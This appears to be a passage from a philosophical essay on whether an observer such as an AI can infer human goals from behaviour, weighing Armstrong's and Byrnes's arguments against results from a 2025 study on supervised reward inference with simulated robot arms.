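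Armstrong is right that watching alone cannot single out the human interpretation, but Byrnes's alien can also be told "this is wanting", which gives it information that the behaviour lacks. In the two-goal example, suppose a reliable informant says that the agent wanted A on one trip. Two steps towards A on that trip then favour a β of 1 over −1 by about 55 to 1. If the agent chooses in the same way on other trips, the observer can work out its goals on those too.

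Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, tested this approach with simulated robot arms. Their program assumed nothing about how behaviour relates to goals, and learned the connection from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. In some sets of examples, the arm consistently went to the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The program could still infer rewards that led to near-optimal performance, because the known rewards let it learn to correct a consistent error. It also learned from gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal but never picked anything up. A robot trained on rewards inferred from these gestures closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards.

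Ten examples would not have been enough for this program. In another test, the arm circled a wrong position. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled situations per task, the program's inferred rewards got the robot 50 per cent of the way to the goal on an easy task and 2 per cent on a hard one. With 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labels per task, the figures rose to 93 and 78 per cent. But the program started with no knowledge of the world. Byrnes's estimate might be more accurate for the learner he assumed, which had already seen a great deal of human life.

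The labels also have to fit the people the learner applies them to. Schwarzer and colleagues assume that the behaviour the program interprets is of the same kind as the behaviour in its training, so a learner trained on one culture could misread another. They were also able to label their examples correctly because they had set the rewards themselves. Nobody has a comparable record of what humans want, so the labels would be what people say about themselves and each other, and the learner would pick up their mistakes along with their knowledge.

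Armstrong's argument still supports a need for assumptions or labels, but not for resemblance itself. People may get the assumptions from being built alike, but programmers can write them into a system like SIMPLE, and a language model can get labels from what people write about their wants. A defender of the necessity claim could correctly object that both still come from human beings, but a system can receive them without having a human body or human emotions.

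The hard case is a reasoner that can only watch people and has had no help from them. Its best guess might be that people, like itself, act to get what they want. This would be only a slight resemblance, and if Minsky is right, almost any intelligent being could make the same guess. The guess would usually lead the reasoner to interpret people as they interpret themselves, though it could never confirm this by watching them.
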